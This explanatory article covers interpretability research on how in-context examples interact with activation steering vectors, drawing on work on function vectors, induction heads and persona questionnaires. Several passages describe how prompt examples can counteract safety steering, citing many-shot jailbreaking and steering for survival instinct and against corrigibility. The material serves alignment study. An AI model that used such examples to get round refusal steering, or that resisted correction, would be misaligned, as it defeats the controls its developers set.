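# How In-Context Examples Override or Shape Steering Vectors in Large Language Models

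## What steering vectors and in-context examples do inside a model

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. It computes these probabilities using its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Two techniques change a trained model's behaviour without changing its weights. One is to put worked examples in the prompt, each an input with its output, from which the model infers how to treat the next input. Each example is called a shot, and N is the number of shots. The other technique is activation steering, which adds a fixed vector (a steering vector) to the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, to make some behaviour more or less likely.

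Steering vectors and in-context examples can both affect the same answer. A developer might steer a model towards refusing dangerous requests while a user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant that complies. Much of the appeal of steering is that it should work whatever the prompt says. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) write in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that steering vectors should change behaviour "regardless of the input", so a happiness vector should make a model act happier even on gloomy text. This matters in practice because, as Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, people build a vector with one set of prompts and then use it with others, where both the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's messages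 differ.

### From tokens to a probability

In a question like those in the persona questionnaires that Bigelow and colleagues used, the model is given a statement about doing whatever it takes to get one's way and answers Yes or No to whether it would say such a thing. An N-shot prompt contains N questions of this kind with their answers, followed by a final question for the model to answer.

The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the computation mostly as addition. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer of the transformer (the architecture of these models) has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which each compute something from the residual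 stream and add the result back to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives the probabilities of "Yes", "No" and every other token.

Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time. Only the attention heads, of which each layer has several, carry information between positions. At position $i$ a head adds

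$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $d_h$ is the size of the head. The matrix $W_{QK}$ scores each earlier position against the current one, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. This is the head's routing: which tokens it reads. The matrix $W_{OV}$ fixes the content, meaning what the head copies from a token once it reads it.

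*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses a thought experiment that shows why the split is useful. The model runs once to record every attention weight, then runs again with those weights frozen. In a toy model with only attention layers, and ignoring normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so separate influences add together. Any non-additive effect in such a model therefore comes from the routing. Real models also have non-linear feed-forward blocks, so routing is only one of several possible causes.

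At each layer and head, the model stores a key (used for scoring) and a value (copied by the head) for every past token. This key-value cache lets the model avoid recomputing all the earlier tokens each time it writes a new one. Each head compares the new token's query with the stored keys and collects the stored values.

At the last position, the residual stream starts as the vector for the last token alone, so everything the examples contribute arrives through attention, at every layer. A head in the first layer can attend only to individual tokens, but a head in the middle layers attends to positions that already contain information from their context, such as an answer token that also carries information about its question. A head's attention weights sum to one, so the more it attends to the examples, the less it attends to the rest of the prompt. One result of attention to the examples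 is a function vector, a direction built from them that makes the model do the demonstrated task even in a prompt without examples.

### Where the vector goes in

A steering vector skips that route. The usual recipe for making one is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. They took multiple-choice questions and appended either the answer letter that matches a behaviour or the letter that matches its opposite. At the position of that letter they recorded the residual stream at some layer $\ell$. The vector is the difference of the two means:

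$$d_\ell=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}a_\ell(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}a_\ell(x)$$

Here $a_\ell(x)$ is the activation on prompt $x$, and $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the prompts with and without the behaviour. Because the two prompts in a pair differ only in the final letter, subtracting their activations should cancel most of what is unrelated to the behaviour. Steering replaces the activation $h$ with $h+m\cdot d$, where $m$ is the steering strength. A negative $m$ steers the model away from the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found that steering the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model had the largest effect at layer 13 and the layers next to it.

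A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic, though residual streams have thousands of dimensions. Suppose the activations are (3, 2) and (1, 2) on two prompts with the behaviour, and (1, 1) and (−1, 1) on two prompts without it. The means are (2, 2) and (0, 1), and their difference is $d$ = (2, 1). If a new prompt gives $h$ = (−1, 1), the steered activation is (1, 2) with $m$ = 1 and (−3, 0) with $m$ = −1.

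The formula doesn't specify which token positions receive the vector, and papers differ on this. An earlier method, as Panickssery and colleagues describe it, added the vector at the first token of the prompt, while they add it at every position after the user's prompt. Tan and colleagues add it only at the last token, and *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) adds it at every position, including the prompt. The choice matters when the prompt is full of examples, so two experiments that both report "steering with 20 shots" may have done rather different things. If the vector is added only after the prompt, the cached keys and values of the examples are the same as without steering, and the vector can only change how new tokens use them. If it is added at every position, the keys and values of the examples also change above the chosen layer.

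*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes a steering vector's effect as spreading vertically through all the later layers and horizontally into future tokens, with repeated additions accumulating until the model is "oversteered". The paper instead edits the key-value cache once, after the model has processed the prompt. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) edits only the cached values, which changes what attention heads copy in the edited layer but leaves that layer's keys unchanged. It also reports that no text would produce the resulting cache. Unlike vectors, in-context examples can only put the model into states that some text produces, because they are text themselves.

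Only part of a steering vector's effect depends on the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues show that the final logits are a sum, with one term for each component that wrote to the residual stream. The vector's own term, $m\cdot d$ times the unembedding matrix, is the same for every prompt apart from a final rescaling. But the later attention heads and feed-forward blocks take the steered activation as input, so their terms change too, and those terms also depend on the rest of the context. If examples alter what a vector does, they must do so through these later components.

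### Log odds, probes and the linear representation hypothesis

Log odds are a better scale than probabilities for comparing the two influences. They are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the behaviour and the probability of its alternative, so zero means even chances. For a Yes/No question, the softmax's denominator cancels, and the log odds of "Yes" are the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Tan and colleagues use this difference as their measure because it is likely to be closer to linear in the activations than a probability is. They fit a straight line to it across seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and call the slope "steerability". A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

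The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts the log odds $z$ back to a probability. Its curve is S-shaped, steep around zero and nearly flat far from it. Adding 2.5 to log odds of −1.5 brings them to 1 and raises the probability from 18% to 73%. Adding 2.5 to log odds of −6 raises the probability from 0.25% to 2.9%, a change barely visible on a graph of probabilities. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes a related criticism of CAA, that it does not account for how much of the behaviour the context is already producing, so the steering strength alone does not determine how the model will act.

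A probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, that researchers train to read a concept from the activations. It computes log odds as $w\cdot h+b$, with learned weights $w$ and constant $b$. If the toy model's probe has $w$ = (1, 0.5) and $b$ = −1, the log odds are −1.5 for the unsteered activation (−1, 1) and 1 for the steered one, (1, 2). Steering adds $w\cdot d$ = 2.5 to the log odds, whatever the starting activation $h$.

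That reasoning underlies the hope that steering works the same way whatever the prompt. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space whose contributions add. Bigelow and colleagues separate three claims that go by this name. The first is that simple probes can read concepts from the activations. The second is that moving the activations along a direction changes the output accordingly. The third is that an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, which they take to be nearly perpendicular, so that changing one barely affects the others. If all three hold, each unit of $m$ adds a constant amount to the log odds of the concept, and from this they build a model in which the effects of steering and examples add.

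The three don't always coincide, though. A probe can show that information is present at one layer, on the prompts used to train the probe, without showing that later layers use that direction in the same way or continue to do so when the context changes. Bigelow and colleagues also limit their claim of a constant push to moderate strengths, because a large enough $m$ takes the activations outside the region where the model's read-out is meaningful.

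### Four meanings of "override"

When people say that examples override a steering vector, they could mean any of four things, each measured in a different way.

In the simplest case, the examples outweigh the vector. In the toy model, examples of the opposite behaviour might move the activation from (−1, 1) to (−5, 1), which makes the log odds −5.5. The vector still adds 2.5, bringing them to −3 and raising the chance of "Yes" from 0.4% to 4.7%, but the model still answers "No". Examples can also leave the vector with little effect when the two agree. In Bigelow and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, many examples of a persona brought the matching answers close to their ceiling at every steering strength. Plotting the log odds against $m$ with the examples held fixed identifies this case, because the examples move the line up or down without changing its slope. A stronger vector can then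 outweigh the examples, but only within limits, since Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers reduced the quality of the text.

Examples might instead change what the vector does. The toy probe's weights stand in for everything the later layers do with the activation, which also depends on the context. Suppose the context turns $w$ from (1, 0.5) into (−1, 0.5). Then $w\cdot d$ is −1.5, and every extra unit of steering makes "Yes" less likely. Here the context changes the slope, shrinking or even reversing it, so increasing $m$ is useless or counterproductive. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that steering had opposite effects at different points in one conversation.

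In Panickssery and colleagues' results, the effects of steering and prompting appear to add for one behaviour but not for another. The researchers combined CAA with system prompts that asked for a behaviour or its opposite, using instructions rather than examples because examples had moved the model less in their first trials. For "survival instinct" in the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector raised the average probability from 0.35 to 0.63 with no system prompt and from 0.26 to 0.54 with an opposing one. Both are increases of about 1.2 in log odds, as is the increase with a supporting prompt. For corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction and change, the vector raised the probability from 0.57 to 0.83 with no prompt but only from 0.53 to 0.59 with an opposing one, so the increase in log odds fell from 1.3 to 0.24. These log-odds figures are rough because they are converted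 from averages over 50 questions, and subtracting the corrigibility vector under the opposing prompt still had a sizeable effect.

A reversed slope alone doesn't show that the in-context examples caused the reversal. Tan and colleagues found that, on several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs, even though the prompts contained no in-context examples. Testing whether the examples are responsible requires comparing the effect of steering on the same question with and without them.

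Examples may also change the steering vector itself, because CAA averages activations over prompts, and those prompts can contain examples. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extracted vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with five examples and some with none. The cosine similarity between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. The researchers also applied the vectors to identical prompts, so any difference in behaviour must come from how the vectors were extracted.

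Lastly, a model can begin its answer under the vector's influence and drop it partway through. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. In 3.8% of its responses, Llama-3.3-70B broke off, started again and gave a better answer, even though the vector was active on every token. The prompts contained no examples, so the question itself counteracted the vector, perhaps along with the model's own output, which becomes context once written. Log odds at the first token of the answer would miss this change. Detecting it requires leaving the vector on and scoring the beginning and end of the answer separately.

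## How examples build a task direction

Researchers have found two ways that in-context examples change the residual stream at the position where the model writes its answer. Some attention heads combine the examples into a direction that represents the demonstrated task, and later layers use that direction to produce the answer. Other heads find examples that resemble the new question and copy their answers. A steering vector can cancel a direction that is already in the residual stream, but heads in later layers may still copy answers from the examples.

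### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model compresses its examples into a single vector. They gave the model several examples, such as "Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and recorded a middle layer's activation at the last arrow, which they called the task vector. They then ran the model on a new query, "Corn →", without any examples, and replaced the arrow's activation at the same layer with the task vector. Using a dummy query kept the answer for "Corn" out of the vector, so only information about the task could carry over. Across 18 tasks (including translation, verb forms and capital cities) and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the models kept 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. Without the examples or the vector, the models reached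 only 10–20%.

Replacing the whole activation doesn't reveal which parts of the model built the vector. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced it to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output at the last token, over many prompts demonstrating the same task. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed a consistent task, and ran the model on these prompts while setting one head at a time to its recorded average. The heads that most raised the probability of the correct answer were the ones that carried information about the task. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the researchers kept the top 10 of 448 heads. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

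$$v_t=\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\bar{a}^{\,t}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads and $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $a$ on prompts for the task. Unlike a CAA vector, this vector is computed without subtracting activations for an opposite behaviour.

Todd and colleagues added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. On prompts without examples, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Adding the layer's average activation instead raised GPT-J's accuracy only to 9.5%, so choosing the right heads made a large difference. These accuracy figures cover only the questions that a model answers correctly when it has ten examples. The vector could also outweigh the wording of a prompt. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym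 for", GPT-J gave an antonym 2.4% of the time without the antonym vector and 52.7% of the time with it.

Function vectors had a much weaker effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers. They conclude that a function vector triggers further computation in later layers rather than simply raising the logits of particular answers. Its effect therefore passes through the same later components that can make a steering vector's effect depend on the context.

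### What each example contributes

Averaging over many prompts hides the effect of each example. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples before it. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on function vectors from individual prompts.

They took the function vector of a prompt to be the sum of the chosen heads' outputs at its last token. To isolate the contribution of example $i$, they blocked the last token's attention to all the other examples, leaving it able to attend only to example $i$ and the query, and recorded the function vector that resulted. This gave one vector $v_i$ for each example. They then looked for weights $w_i$ that would rebuild the full prompt's vector:

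$$v_{\mathrm{FV}}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights come from a least-squares regression over a batch of $B$ prompts, all sharing the same weights:

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i v_i^{(b)}-v_{\mathrm{FV}}^{(b)}\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The last term discourages large weights. The weights are shared across prompts, so $w_1$ applies to whichever example comes first. This makes the test fairly strict. A head's output is always a weighted sum of the values it reads, but the softmax computes new attention weights for each prompt, and removing an example changes them. If these attention weights varied a lot between prompts, a single set of $w_i$ would fit badly.

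A made-up case with three examples shows the arithmetic. The task is to put verbs into the past tense, and the examples are "let → let", "make → made" and "set → set". Only "make → made" shows that the task is about tense, since the other two would also fit the task of repeating the word. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for "past tense" and one for "repeat the word", with $v_1$ = (1, 2), $v_2$ = (4, 0) and $v_3$ = (1, 2). With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the sum is

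$$0.2\,(1,2)+0.3\,(4,0)+0.5\,(1,2)=(1.9,\;1.4)$$

which hardly favours one task over the other. With weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the same three vectors add up to (3.1, 0.6), which is mostly "past tense". To score the fit, one compares the sum with the function vector from the full prompt. If that were (3.0, 0.8), the cosine similarity would be 0.998.

The test covered ten tasks and six models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, three from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Meta's Llama 3 family. On the smallest Gemma model, with three or five examples, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.925 for every task. The average R², the share of the variation in the function vectors that the sum reproduces, was at least 0.875.

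These figures are less impressive given a control in which Wang and colleagues rebuilt each function vector using examples from a different prompt for the same task. The cosine similarity was still often 0.80–0.85, and R² 0.70–0.80, so much of the direction is common to every prompt for the task. Using the prompt's own examples still helps, reducing the angle between the rebuilt and original vectors from 32–37 degrees to 22 degrees or less. A second control randomly rearranged the coordinates of the example vectors and flipped some of their signs, which reduced the similarity to almost nothing.

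The rebuilt vectors also worked when the researchers inserted them into prompts without examples. In slides for the paper, Wang and colleagues report that the rebuilt vectors reached at least 97% of the original function vectors' accuracy. Both accuracies are best cases, because the researchers searched over layers and strengths for each vector, multiplying it by as much as 25 on the small Gemma model. A vector may have less effect at its natural strength inside the original prompt.

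There is less evidence for long prompts. Wang and colleagues ran a preliminary check with 20 examples, on two tasks and two Gemma models. With the models otherwise intact, the cosine similarities were between 0.85 and 0.92, and the rebuilt vectors achieved 82–112% of the original accuracy. A sum with fixed weights is still a reasonable approximation at that length, though less close than for shorter prompts, and it may not hold for prompts with hundreds of examples.

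### How context shifts weight to the clearer examples

In the made-up case, the result depended on the weight of "make → made". Wang and colleagues studied how models set such weights by building prompts in which about two-thirds of the examples were ambiguous. These examples included verbs like "let", French words spelled as in English ("menu → menu"), Chinese characters that are the same in simplified and traditional script, Japanese translations that would also be correct Chinese, and names that are already capitalized.

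The researchers compared the intact model with a version in which they cut attention between the examples, so the model processed each one in isolation and only the last token could attend to them all. In this version, the function-vector heads mostly favoured the latest examples on ordinary tasks, but paid more attention to the clear examples on ambiguous tasks. This preference for clear examples came from the keys. When the researchers gave ambiguous examples the keys of clear ones, or the reverse, the preference disappeared and position mattered most again.

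Letting the examples attend to one another made the preference much stronger. In one set of ten-shot past-tense prompts, the three clear examples received 32% of the heads' attention when the model processed the examples in isolation and 61% in the intact model. The fitted weights shifted similarly in five-shot prompts for the same task. The weights of the two clear examples rose from 0.21 and 0.32 to 0.39 and 0.50, while the weight of the last example, which was ambiguous, fell from 0.35 to about zero. For the Japanese task, however, attention was spread almost as evenly over the examples in the intact model as when they were processed in isolation.

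On ordinary tasks, where all the examples are informative, context instead reduced the bias towards recent examples. With ten examples of countries and their capitals, the average position of the heads' attention moved from 5.98 to 5.44, close to the 5.5 that even attention would give.

Context could improve the function vector by changing the heads' routing or the content they copy. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues paired queries and keys from each of two versions of the model with values from each version, and measured how well the function vector from each of the four pairings worked. Across 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, prompt length and arrangement, changes in routing improved accuracy by at least 5 percentage points in 146. Changes in content did so in 56, and routing produced a similar gain in all but three of those. On ordinary tasks, neither change made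 a difference of that size in 48 of 90 combinations.

The routing depended much more on the examples than on the question. For most ambiguous tasks, when the researchers computed the last token's query using examples from an unrelated task, attention moved away from the clear examples. Replacing the question instead mostly reduced the total attention to the examples. Capitalisation was the exception, with the question mattering more. These results go against a common assumption in theories of in-context learning that a model gives most weight to the examples that resemble the question.

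Wang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model with two possible tasks and a single attention head, the best solution gives ambiguous examples less attention than clear ones whenever a prompt contains both. The proof relies on penalties for large vectors and for abrupt changes in the output, so it shows why this weighting could be useful but not why real models learned it.

The number of examples in a prompt is therefore only a rough guide to how strongly it pushes the model toward a task. Two prompts with ten examples each can produce quite different task directions if more of the examples in one are clear. Adding ambiguous examples may also do little to dilute the clear ones. Each head's attention weights sum to one, so the task direction behaves more like a weighted average than a sum, and doubling the number of similar examples shouldn't double its length.

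### Copying answers from earlier examples

Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues first identified, do the simplest kind of copying. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, then when A appears again, an induction head attends to B and makes it more likely to come next. Exact repetition is rare in a prompt full of examples, but a head can do something similar with looser matches. Given the question "beet", it might attend to the answers that followed "tomato" and "garlic", because all three are vegetables, and make those answers more likely.

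Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied what happens when the examples in a prompt have wrong labels. They used 14 text classification datasets and swapped the labels consistently, so that in a given prompt every positive review might carry the label "negative". With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower when the labels were wrong than when they were right. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the swapped label about twice as often with 40 wrong examples as with none, which shows that it was imitating the examples and not just making random errors.

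To see where in the model this happened, Halawi and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at each layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and wrong examples. The two diverged at a "critical layer", between layers 13 and 14 of GPT-J's 28 on nearly every dataset. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with wrong ones. When they switched off all the attention heads after layer 16, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 37% to 48% with wrong examples and fell by only about one point with correct ones. Switching off the feed-forward blocks instead had almost no effect.

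They then picked the five heads in GPT-J that attended most strongly to the labels of examples in the same class as the question. Removing these five, about 1% of the model's heads, reduced the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples by 38.9% on average. They chose the heads using only a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals, so the result is more convincing because the effect carried over to sentiment and topic classification.

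It is unclear how far this result extends. Removing the heads left more than half of the gap, and when only half of the labels were swapped, it reduced the gap by 15%. In the larger GPT-NeoX model, switching off the late attention heads did not improve accuracy when the examples were wrong. Halawi and colleagues also note that setting a head's output to zero can put the model into an unnatural state, which may affect the results.

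Later work has disputed how much induction heads matter. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them with function-vector heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt gave each head an induction score, using repeated sequences of random tokens, and a function-vector score, using the method of Todd and colleagues. The top 2% of heads on each measure did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the two scores were correlated, and a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of the heads in its model.

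That correlation had made earlier experiments misleading. Removing induction heads harms few-shot accuracy, but when Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters did no more harm than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads started as induction heads early in training and changed later, while none changed in the opposite direction.

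Models may still copy answers from examples. Yin and Steinhardt's induction score measures how strongly a head matches identical tokens, but the heads that Halawi and colleagues removed match questions of the same class, so they could score poorly on random sequences. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) also distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from "concept induction heads", which can copy a concept that takes several tokens to write. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads in the middle layers that attend to the last item of each example and continue an abstract pattern. It argues that their outputs can be regarded as function vectors, which makes copying harder to separate from building a task direction.

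The type of task probably also affects how much a model copies from the examples. If the examples are "make → made" and "buy → bought", the prompt doesn't contain the answer for "swim", so the model can't copy it and has to apply a rule. In a classification task, the correct label usually appears several times, and in a Yes/No questionnaire it may appear in every example. Many of the standard function-vector tasks resemble the verb task, so experiments on them may understate how much models copy when the possible answers are few and repeated.

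### What a steering vector can cancel

Together, these findings suggest how examples could counteract steering, but this is an inference because none of the experiments added a behavioural steering vector to a prompt whose examples demonstrate the opposite behaviour. A vector added at one layer can oppose the task direction that the examples have produced by that point. But attention heads in later layers can still attend to the examples, whose cached keys and values are unchanged if steering starts only after the prompt. These heads can then add the demonstrated answer to the residual stream again.

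Suppose that a model gives "Yes" a 50% probability without examples. Adding examples that answer "Yes" raises the log odds of "Yes" by 2 through the task direction and by another 1.5 through later heads that copy the label. The total is 3.5, or a 97% probability of "Yes". A steering vector that contributes −2 cancels the task direction's contribution, but the copying heads keep the probability at 82%. If more examples make the copying stronger, a steering strength that was enough for a short prompt will be too weak for a longer one.

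This is plausible given where people usually add steering vectors. Panickssery and colleagues found that steering worked best at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. In the base version of that model, Halawi and colleagues saw the effects of right and wrong examples diverge at layers 13 to 17. The comparison is loose because the versions and tasks differ, but it puts the steering vector at or just before the layers where wrong examples begin to take effect.

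The strongest evidence against the explanation comes from Hendel and colleagues, who left the examples for one task in the prompt and inserted the task vector for another. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, its output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the examples but evidently made little use of them.

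That experiment is limited evidence about steering for two reasons. Hendel and colleagues replaced the whole activation, which removed everything the model had gathered from the examples at that position, whereas steering only adds to the activation. Their tasks also gave later heads little to copy, because the right answer was a new word or letter, or part of the question itself. Later heads also had little to copy in the shuffled-answer prompts that Todd and colleagues used, where adding a function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39% to 91%, because the wrong answers did not consistently point to any one alternative. A stronger test would add a vector to a prompt in which every example gives the same opposing label, then check whether removing the late copying heads makes steering more effective.

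Steering also changes the queries of the later heads, and Wang and colleagues found in experiments that changing the last token's query can change which examples a head attends to. A steering vector might therefore weaken or strengthen the copying, so the constant +1.5 in the calculation above is a simplification.

### How widely the findings hold

The early papers on task vectors and function vectors each tested a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 11 tasks and up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It measured how much of a model's five-example accuracy each vector could restore when the prompt had no examples. The table gives the percentage of model–task combinations where this share exceeded each level.

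| Share of five-shot accuracy restored | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

These figures are generous because the researchers used the best layer for each combination. For the "best settings" column, they also chose the best vector strength and number of heads. Even so, function vectors restored less than half of the five-shot accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations.

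The number of heads needed varied widely. Todd and colleagues needed only 10 for GPT-J. In Da Silva and colleagues' test of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on capital cities, the function vector had no effect until they included 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512, or half. Translation from English also needed more heads than translation into English. The best layer also differed between models and tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer. Further training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning, tended to make function vectors work better and task vectors worse. The researchers compared the models' architectures but found no feature that explained the differences.

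When a function vector fails, the model may still have learned from its examples, since the vector was judged against the accuracy the model reached with them. The information may be spread over many heads and layers, so that no single vector at one layer can reproduce it. If so, it would probably also be hard to cancel with a steering vector added at one layer. Wang and colleagues' decomposition starts from function-vector heads they had already located, in six models from two families, so it does not show how examples combine in models where a few heads are not enough to carry the task.

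## Examples and steering added together in persona questionnaires

Bigelow and colleagues gave a model up to 128 examples of a persona while steering it towards or away from that persona at many strengths, then measured how likely it was to give the persona's answer to a new question. An equation with four fitted numbers predicts the results closely. In this equation, the examples and the steering vector each add to the log odds of the persona's answer, and neither affects how much the other adds.

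The researchers interpret the equation in terms of belief. They treat examples as evidence that the persona applies, and steering as a change in how strongly the model leaned towards the persona before it saw any examples. The equation is much better supported than this interpretation.

### The questionnaires

The personas come from the same collection of model-written questionnaires that Tan and colleagues used. Three are the "dark triad" personality traits of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). The other two are moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Bigelow and colleagues chose personas whose answers models rarely give without examples, but give almost every time after 128 examples or fewer. The results therefore cover behaviours that models pick up quickly, and may not apply to behaviours that take more examples to learn.

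Each dataset has 1,000 Yes/No questions, and the persona's answer is "Yes" to half of them. A vector that only made "Yes" more likely would therefore help on half of the questions and hurt on the other half, and copying the most common answer from the examples would do no better. To match the persona on average, the model has to relate the persona to each new question, although attention heads that copy answers from similar questions could still contribute.

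The researchers built CAA vectors in the usual way, from single questions with the two possible answers. In an exploratory test, vectors built from prompts with several examples unexpectedly had a weaker effect than single-question vectors of the same length. The researchers tried steering at every second layer and kept the layer with the largest effect, which was layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, layer 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B.

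The main experiment combined 33 steering strengths $m$, from −10 to 10, with 25 numbers of examples, from 0 to 128. Each combination used 100 sampled sequences of examples, each ending with a new question, for a total of 82,500 measurements per model and dataset. All the examples showed the persona's answers, so a positive $m$ steers toward the same answers as the examples and a negative $m$ steers away from them.

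### How much evidence the examples add

Bayes' rule gives the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some evidence. Let $c$ be the hypothesis that the persona applies, $c'$ the hypothesis that it doesn't, and $x$ the examples in the prompt. In logarithms, the rule is a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the log prior odds, which describe the model's leaning before any examples. The second is the weight of the evidence, which measures how much more probable the examples are if the persona applies than if it doesn't. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model gives the persona's answer with probability $p(c\mid x)$, so the log odds of the behaviour equal the log odds of the belief.

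The evidence term is based on the assumption that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log probability for every example that contradicts it. All $N$ examples match the persona, so $c$ loses nothing and $c'$ loses an amount proportional to $N$. If the log prior odds were −4 and each example added 1, four examples would make the odds even and eight would raise the probability of the persona's answer to 98%.

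Real models respond more gradually. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) tested prompts with hundreds of demonstrations of undesirable behaviour and found that their effectiveness follows a power law, up to hundreds of shots. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary of the same work, reports that performance on a set of harmless tasks follows the same kind of power law. Bigelow and colleagues write the loss on the $n$-th example, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its answer, as

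$$L(n)\approx L(\infty)+\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}},\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

Here $L(\infty)$ is the loss that remains however many examples there are, $A$ sets how much there is to gain from examples, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the gains shrink. Adding up the part above $L(\infty)$ over $N$ examples gives

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}\approx\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

They use this total as the weight of evidence, instead of an amount proportional to $N$. The step comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which uses it to convert a network's training updates into the number of updates an ideal Bayesian learner would need for the same improvement. With $\gamma$ = 1 and $\alpha$ = 0.5, the evidence is the square root of $N$. The first example adds 1 to the log odds, but raising the total from 9 to 10 takes 19 examples, from $N$ = 81 to $N$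 = 100.

This discount is in the equation because models had shown a power law in earlier experiments, and it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. An ideal learner would give the hundredth example as much weight as the first if the examples were independent. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which applies the same curve to models that learn graphs from context, attributes the diminishing returns to correlation between observations. That is plausible for these questionnaires, where the hundredth question about manipulating people adds little to the first 99.

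### The full equation and the crossover point

The steering term works as it did for the toy probe, where steering adds $m(w\cdot d)$ to the log odds whatever the prompt. Writing $a$ for $w\cdot d$ and $b$ for the log prior odds gives the equation that Bigelow and colleagues fit:

$$\text{log odds}=b+a\,m+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

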